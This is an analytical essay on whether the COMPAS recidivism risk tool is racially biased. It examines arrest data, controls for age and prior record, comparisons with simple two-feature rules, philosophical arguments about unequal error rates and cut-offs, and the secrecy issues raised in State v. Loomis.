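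The evidence on violent crime is mixed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato et al., 2021) used police reports of violent offences in 16 states from 2007 to 2016 to compare how often black and white offenders were arrested. The size and direction of the racial difference varied with the characteristics of the crime. Bao and colleagues cite the study to caution against treating violent arrests as an unbiased measure. Because the direction varied, one also cannot assume that arrests always exaggerate black offending. The study covers only offences that police recorded, so it cannot show how many went unreported.

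The objection to controlling for criminal history is strongest when the record consists of minor arrests. COMPAS's general score counts prior arrests of all kinds. Its violence score relies more on age, and part of the history it uses concerns violence, so unequal drug enforcement should affect it less.

In Jabri's analysis, the difference in priors accounted for 0.20 standard deviations of the gap in scores, and about 0.23 remained unexplained after controlling for age, record and charge. Nobody knows how much of the difference in priors in Broward came from heavier policing of the same conduct, but if it were half, the gap not explained by age or conduct would rise by 0.10, to about 0.33.

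Recidivism in these data also means an arrest or charge, so the outcome has the same flaw as the record. If the two men in the first example each commit three more offences within two years, and their chances of arrest for each offence stay at one in ten and one in five, the white man has a 27% chance of at least one new arrest and the black man a 49% chance. A score that ranked the black man higher because of his four priors would look accurate, even though the two men commit the same number of offences.

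Errors in recorded reoffending also affect ProPublica's error rates. If police miss more of the offences that white defendants commit, some of the white defendants counted as false positives did reoffend. They were probably riskier than the people who stayed out of trouble, so counting them as non-reoffenders would raise the measured white false positive rate. The true racial gap could then be wider than 21 points, and unequal policing could be making the published figures look better for COMPAS than they should.

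### The case for using prior record

Courts used criminal history long before risk software existed. The federal sentencing guidelines base the recommended range on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history. A judge without COMPAS would still see the record, and the software would be unusual if it left out something the law tells judges to consider. COMPAS counts both arrests and past sentences, but the argument for using criminal history is stronger for convictions than for arrests, which require less proof.

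Prior record also helps predict new arrests. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) estimated how much accuracy a model predicting recidivism in the COMPAS data would lose if it had to remove the effect of race along each path. Removing the path through prior offences and the current charge reduced the model's performance by about 12% on a standard measure of how well it ranks people by risk. Removing the path through age and sex reduced it by 6%, and removing the direct effect hardly reduced it. A county that refused to let race influence predictions through the record would therefore lose a noticeable amount of accuracy.

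Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that if arrests are biased, accuracy is a poor measure of what is lost, because a model that matches arrests less closely might match real offending better. This could happen, as the example of the two men shows. But they also say that no evidence supports the presumption that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on arrests.

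For violent crime, arrests can be checked against a federal survey that asks households about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they called the police, and asks victims to describe the offender. Beck's *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021) compares the two. Black people made up 13% of the population but 36% of those arrested for rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The racial make-up of the offenders described by victims did not differ significantly from that of the people arrested. Victims can be mistaken, and national totals may hide local differences, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that police bias explains most of the racial disparity in arrests for serious violence.

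Another argument for controlling for prior record is that no obviously better control is available. Without it, the comparison would treat a man with ten robberies and a man with none as alike, and any real difference in offending between racial groups would look like bias in the tool. Controlling only for convictions for serious violence would be less exposed to unequal policing, but most defendants have no such convictions, so it would account for very little of the variation in their records.

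These arguments give reasons to accept a racial difference in scores that comes through the record, but they don't make the record neutral. The reasons are stronger for a robbery conviction than for a drug arrest where prosecutors dropped the charges, yet a regression with a single count of priors gives both the same weight.

### Why age is not entirely neutral either

Age looks like a safer control than criminal history, because police decisions can't change it. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) attributes 2.6 percentage points of the gap in recidivism in the COMPAS data to age and sex. Most of that seems to come from age, which accounts for 2.2 points, while sex accounts for 0.4.

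But the Broward file contains only people the police arrested, and arrests may depend on race and age together. Suppose a hypothetical city has equal numbers of black and white residents, with the same ages and rates of offending in both groups. Each group has 200 offenders under 25 and 100 older ones. Police arrest half of the older offenders in each group, half of the young black offenders and a quarter of the young white offenders.

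| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested, under 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Arrested, 25 or older | 50 | 50 |
| Share of those arrested who are under 25 | 67% | 50% |

In a file of these arrests, black defendants would be younger than white defendants, even though black residents are no younger than white residents. A rule that labelled everyone under 25 higher risk would flag 67% of the black defendants and 50% of the white ones. A researcher who controlled for age would find no racial difference and might attribute the whole gap to demography, even though it came from how police treated young black people.

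The diagrams described above do not capture this. They join race and age with a two-headed arrow, which means the two are associated for unspecified reasons. Plečko and Bareinboim say explicitly that their model takes no position on the historical and social processes behind the association. "Spurious" is therefore a technical description of the age gap and does not rule out unjust causes.

Broward's age gap may have a more ordinary explanation, such as an older white population in the county. To find out, researchers would need the ages of all residents and a measure of offending that does not depend on arrest, and ProPublica's file has neither.

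Selection by arrest could also affect comparisons between people of the same age and record. If police arrest some black residents for conduct they would overlook in white residents, a black man with no priors may be in the data for something trivial, while a white man with no priors had to do something worse to be arrested. The two would look identical in a regression. Bao and colleagues describe a further selection after arrest, since a defendant held in jail cannot be arrested again. If judges detain black and white defendants at different rates, the data on later behaviour do not come from a representative sample of either group.

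## What the simple rules imply about bias in COMPAS

A rule that uses only age and number of priors has error rates almost as unequal across races as those of COMPAS. From results like this, Rudin and colleagues inferred that ProPublica's error rates are not evidence of bias in COMPAS itself. The inference holds if bias means secretly using race. It is much weaker for other kinds of bias, because a simple rule can match COMPAS's error rates without giving the same people the same labels. It also leaves open whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, which philosophers and legal scholars dispute.

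Rudin and colleagues also accused ProPublica of contradicting itself. They took its regression, which controlled for age and criminal history, to mean that ProPublica would accept a tool that depended only on those two factors. But such a tool would still fail ProPublica's comparison of error rates. They asked whether the reporters would have published the same article about a rule based on age. The contradiction is less clear than they suggest, because a person can think it unfair to use age and still control for it to find out whether anything else affects the score.

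### Why the gap does not reveal a hidden use of race

COMPAS's false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The two-feature rule, which doesn't use race, has a gap of 20 points, so we would expect a gap of about this size from a tool that relies on age and criminal record and ignores race. The gap in COMPAS therefore gives almost no reason to think that it secretly uses race.

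The philosopher Robert Long makes the same point without crime data in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). He imagines a caving trip whose organisers exclude people with long strides because they are probably too tall. The rule takes no account of sex, yet in his figures it excludes 20% of the women and 50% of the men who would have fitted.

Long concludes that unequal false positive rates do not imply the use of proxies either. This is correct in general, but he also says that COMPAS's inputs are proxies for race only in a weak sense. His list of likely inputs is the seven features that Dressel and Farid chose for their own model. The company's list also includes drug problems and a subscale on work and schooling, the inputs most likely to act as proxies.

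### What matching error rates leave open

Dressel and Farid trained their rule to predict new arrests, not to imitate COMPAS. Two tools can have the same error rates and make their mistakes about different people. The published totals show how little they reveal about this:

| Mistake | COMPAS | Age and priors | Most people in common | Fewest people in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, false positives | 805 | about 820 | 805 | 0 |
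| White defendants, false positives | 349 | about 375 | 349 | 0 |
| Black defendants, false negatives | 532 | about 410 | 410 | 0 |
| White defendants, false negatives | 461 | about 445 | 445 | 0 |

Of the 1,795 black defendants in the file without a new arrest, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 and the rule wrongly flagged 820, but these could be entirely different people. Across all 6,150 black and white defendants, the totals are consistent with the two tools agreeing on anywhere from 32% to 97% of labels. The true figure must be well above the minimum, because both tools rely on age and criminal record, but there seems to be no published estimate.

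The closest available figures suggest that COMPAS and the two-feature rule would often disagree. Chouldechova and G'Sell found that COMPAS and a rule based only on priors gave different labels to 32% of defendants, and Dressel and Farid's online participants disagreed with COMPAS on 31% of them. If the two-feature rule differed from COMPAS as often, almost 2,000 of the 6,150 defendants would get a different label. Rudin and colleagues plotted COMPAS violence scores against the predictions of a model they trained on the Broward data, and found that COMPAS rated many people much higher than the model did and many others lower. They gave no rate of agreement, and they noted that information missing from the data could explain scores that look too high.

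ProPublica's regression tested whether race still matters after controlling for age and criminal history, and the two tools differ on this too. The two-feature rule cannot have a racial gap among people of the same age with the same number of priors. COMPAS seems to have one, according to Chouldechova's regression of false positives, although missing records could account for some of it. The overall gap is nearly the same for both tools, but differences in age and priors explain all of the rule's gap and, if her estimate is even roughly right, only part of COMPAS's.

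The company, equivant, had a different objection to the comparison, which was that Dressel and Farid had no independent validation sample. They tested their rule on defendants who were not in its training data but came from the same county and years. COMPAS was built on data from other people, so the rule had an advantage in accuracy. The objection does not explain why the rule's errors differ by race, but it is a reason not to assume that the rule and COMPAS would match as closely in another county.

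### The argument that unequal error rates are not unfair

Northpointe and Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS because its scores meant about the same thing for both races. Neither explained at length why a black defendant who does not reoffend should accept a higher risk of being wrongly labeled high-risk. Philosophers later gave arguments for that position.

In Long's example, a teacher has two sections of 30 students and gives every paper an A or a B. In both sections, 20% of the Bs she gives are wrong.

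| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 / 20 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |

A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student in section 1 who deserved an A. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B there was just as likely to be wrong. He argues that if nobody in a group has reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody in it has a complaint of unfair treatment based on group membership. By the same argument, a black defendant with a COMPAS score of 8 has no such complaint if an 8 is wrong equally often for white defendants.

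In Long's example, an A is right 90% of the time in section 1 (18 of 20) but only 60% of the time in section 2 (6 of 10), so an A does not mean the same thing in both sections. The teacher could have produced these results by applying one standard, if the best papers in section 2 looked more like B papers, or by marking section 2 more harshly. If she marked it more harshly, the student would have good reason to prefer section 1, although a B would still be wrong 20% of the time in both. Long's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that the teacher treats the two sections alike. Whether COMPAS treats racial groups alike is part of the dispute.

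The philosopher Brian Hedden avoids this difficulty by using coins. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he gives each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then assigns people to two rooms at random. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has 12 coins labelled 75% and 8 labelled 12.5%. Room B has 10 labelled 60% and 10 labelled 40%. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, half of the people in each room get heads, but the errors differ:

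| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 | 4 / 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 / 10 | 4 / 10 |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 9 / 12 | 6 / 10 |

In Hedden's coin example, the algorithm ignores the rooms, and no better prediction is possible. Error rates still differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal, because room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 50%, and these are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that equal error rates cannot be a necessary condition of fairness.

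The example also weakens Northpointe's defense of COMPAS. In the last row the predictions are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so a fair algorithm can also fail predictive parity, the test the company relied on. Of eleven statistical tests, Hedden retains only calibration within each group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a chapter on correcting algorithms after they are built, denies that even calibration is necessary, because people do not think that a lack of it makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased. The chapter is open to adjustments that would counteract unequal false positive rates.

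In a reply to Hedden, Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction require different standards of fairness, so a result about coins need not apply to people (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). Hedden had already granted that race, unlike a room, affects people's circumstances and has been a basis of oppression. These differences do not refute his argument, which needs only one fair algorithm with unequal error rates, but they limit what it implies about COMPAS. The coin predictions are fair because the coins' labels are accurate and have nothing to do with the rooms, whereas nobody outside the company can check COMPAS's inputs in that way. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, and that how strong that evidence is depends on the population.

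### The argument from unequal burdens

A false positive can lead to an innocent person being jailed, whatever caused the error. ProPublica's supporters think that if a system harms one race this way more often, the difference should have to be justified. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick 2020) puts the burden at 384 black defendants, about 10% of the black defendants in the file. This is how many black defendants without a new arrest would have avoided a higher-risk label if their false positive rate had matched the white rate. The paper describes it as the difference between the numbers of misclassified black and white defendants, but that difference is 456.

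Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) develops this argument further. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness is mostly about how to act, so a measure of belief is the wrong one. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, which indicates how a tool trades one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's file, COMPAS made 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants (805 to 532) and 0.8 among white defendants (349 to 461). A court that deliberately accepted more wrongful detentions of black people than of white people to avoid each wrongful release would be treating black people unfairly.

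But unequal ratios can arise without any such decision. The two-feature rule's ratios are about 2.0 for black defendants and 0.8 for white defendants, so by this measure it looks slightly worse than COMPAS. In the earlier example of two kinds of people, a rule that treated everyone of the same risk alike had ratios of 2.0 and 0.9. Hellman accepts that an unequal ratio is not itself unfair, but she regards it as an important reason to suspect unfairness. She also notes that more accurate prediction would reduce the problem.

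Hellman and Hedden both treat a gap in error rates as possible evidence of unfairness, but not as proof, so their views are closer than the labels "for" and "against" error rates suggest.

Long has another objection to requiring equal error rates. Suppose a high COMPAS score led to a cash payment instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would lose a payment that white defendants at the same risk would get. A supporter of the burden argument can reply that a mistaken payment is not a burden, so there would be nothing to equalise. This is a good reply, but it gives up the idea that equal false positive rates are a general test of fairness, because it makes fairness depend on the harm, which the error rate helps to measure.

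United States discrimination law has a more established way to argue about unintended burdens. Demirchyan (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, explains that under Title VII, the federal employment statute, a claimant first shows unequal selection rates. An employer who claims business necessity must also show that no alternative would have less adverse impact. Title VII does not cover risk scores in criminal courts, so this is only an analogy, but it separates questions that people often conflate when they argue about COMPAS.

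COMPAS would clearly meet the first requirement, since it labels 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants higher risk. This requirement concerns selection rates, so a claimant would not need to compare error rates. The company could then argue that courts need to predict new offences. As a proposed alternative, the two-feature rule would help the company, because it is about as accurate as COMPAS but labels 62% of black defendants and 37% of white defendants higher risk. It is simpler and cheaper, but no less harmful to black defendants. Jabri's scores without the neighbourhood component would be a better candidate, because they narrowed the racial gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

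Demirchyan warns that proposed laws on artificial intelligence often forbid unjustified group differences without saying which differences count. Since no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, developers and critics can each pick a measure that supports their case, much as Northpointe and ProPublica did. Equal selection rates can also be a poor standard, because men reoffend more often than women and few people would call a tool unfair for reflecting that.

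Humerick proposes building race into the tool to equalise its error rates, on the model of affirmative action in university admissions. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, so that model has lost most of its legal support. Hellman argued in 2020 that the law restricted the use of race in algorithms less than many people assumed, but she, like Humerick, wrote before that decision.

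### The cut-off is a choice about values

Even if the scores were beyond criticism, someone would have to decide which of them justify detention or closer supervision. Long sets out the decision as a comparison of costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula he gives reduces to:

threshold = cost of a wrongful detention ÷ (cost of a wrongful detention + cost of a wrongful release)

A judge who considers wrongful detention and wrongful release equally bad should detain people whose risk is above 50%. If a wrongful detention is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. If a wrongful release is twice as bad, it falls to 33%. Choosing the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is also a value judgment, because it counts both kinds equally.

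In the Broward data, corrected for ProPublica's error, 55% of black defendants and 49% of white defendants labelled higher risk were arrested again. These averages cover deciles 5 to 10, so the figures for decile 5 alone are probably lower. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 5 or more would therefore, in effect, treat a wrongful release as worse than a wrongful detention. This policy would produce about 1,150 false positives and 690 false negatives among black and white defendants combined. The imbalance would be larger for pretrial detention, because fewer people are arrested in the months before trial than within two years.

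Raising the cut-off to 8 would reduce the number of false positives from 805 to roughly 290 among black defendants and from 349 to roughly 75 among white defendants, but more people who went on to be arrested would also get a lower label. The formula, its inputs and everyone's scores would stay the same.

Long thinks that different cut-offs for black and white defendants could be justified if detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities. He also allows that false positives may do more damage where they are already common. He objects to adjusting the cut-offs just to make the false positive rates equal.

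Developers often make these choices. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin found that developers of recidivism tools make many decisions about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment without guidance from the law. With COMPAS, the responsibility is divided. Northpointe set the cutoffs between low, medium and high, each agency picks the norm group, and judges decide what to do with the result.

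### Secrecy and what judges learn about a score

Rudin and colleagues argue that the debate over definitions of fairness distracts from the secrecy of COMPAS, which would be easier to fix. They argue that COMPAS is no more accurate than rules anyone can read, so courts gain nothing from its secrecy. And because outsiders have to guess how the formula works, they can wrongly conclude that it is biased or that it is not. Rudin and colleagues believe that ProPublica's regression was one such mistake. In their rejoinder, they suggest that the reporters would not have written the article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history.

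Secrecy can also harm individuals. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS assessment, which he noticed only after the decision. He knew which answer was wrong, but according to Rudin and colleagues, he could not show that it had changed his score without the formula. Other people can recalculate a public score and find such errors, but publishing the formula does not prevent them. In California, a mistyped criminal history in a simple, public scoring system contributed to the release of a man who then killed a bystander.

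Northpointe replied that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answered that the "agency" does not include the person being scored. They reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

The leading court case on this secrecy is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis with five counts as the driver in a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS had rated him high risk. Humerick recounts that Loomis argued that using the score at his sentencing violated due process. An expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

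The court allowed judges to continue using COMPAS but required them to explain the other factors behind a sentence. It also required any presentence report containing a COMPAS score to include a written warning about the tool's limitations. One is that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores. Another is that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.

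A judge who reads the warning learns that a problem may exist, but not how to correct for it. Building on a comment by the law professor Brandon Garrett, Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who does not know how many points a defendant got for his age cannot sensibly weigh that score against, say, a new drug treatment programme. He must either ignore the score or largely defer to it. The scores also leave out the current charge, which a judge might easily assume they include. The warning about race also gives no method of correction, and a judge who responded by mentally lowering every black defendant's score could make matters worse, since black defendants had new arrests at least as often as white defendants with the same score.

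Chouldechova agreed that openness is important but thought Rudin and colleagues expected too much from it. Her commentary, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), argues that algorithms "do not do very much" beyond informing decisions that people make. Risk is only one consideration in those decisions, and there is no equation for the others. According to Rudin and colleagues, she also argued that a simple model may not make bias from unrepresentative data any easier to detect.

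The two-feature rule supports her, because its error rates are just as open to dispute even though it is public and very simple. Publishing the COMPAS formula would show whether race is an input and how heavily employment, education and drug problems count, but it would not settle whether arrests measure offending equally well for both races or how many false positives a county should accept.

### Where bias could enter

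The claim that COMPAS is biased can refer to a problem at any of five points between a defendant's life and a judge's decision, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Possible source | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The formula: does it use race? | The company's list of inputs, which omits race. Imitation models find a racial difference but cannot say whether race or a missing input causes it. |
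| The inputs: do they carry racial differences into the score? | ProPublica's and Chouldechova's regressions, and Jabri's neighbourhood data. The questionnaire answers would be much better. |
| The recorded outcome: do arrests reflect offending equally? | Comparisons of arrests with surveys of drug use and of crime victims. The Broward file has no such measure. |
| The cut-off: who bears the mistakes? | Error rates at different deciles, together with a judgement about the cost of each mistake. |
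| Use by judges: does the score change what happens to people? | Court records from before and after a county adopts the tool, such as those studied by Bahl and colleagues. |

The simple rules are mainly evidence about the top row, where they remove one reason for suspicion. They are weaker evidence about the inputs, because a rule without questions on work or schooling cannot show how those questions affect COMPAS scores. They are no evidence that the recorded outcome is unbiased. Dressel and Farid trained and tested their rule on arrests, so if the police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the rule and COMPAS could share that bias and still look equally accurate.

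The forward test by Flores and colleagues has the same limitation, because it also relies on later arrests. Long, who rejects equal error rates as a measure of fairness, considers this the more serious problem. He argues that if judges read a COMPAS score as the chance of a new crime when it really predicts a new arrest, the score may be miscalibrated by race for that use.
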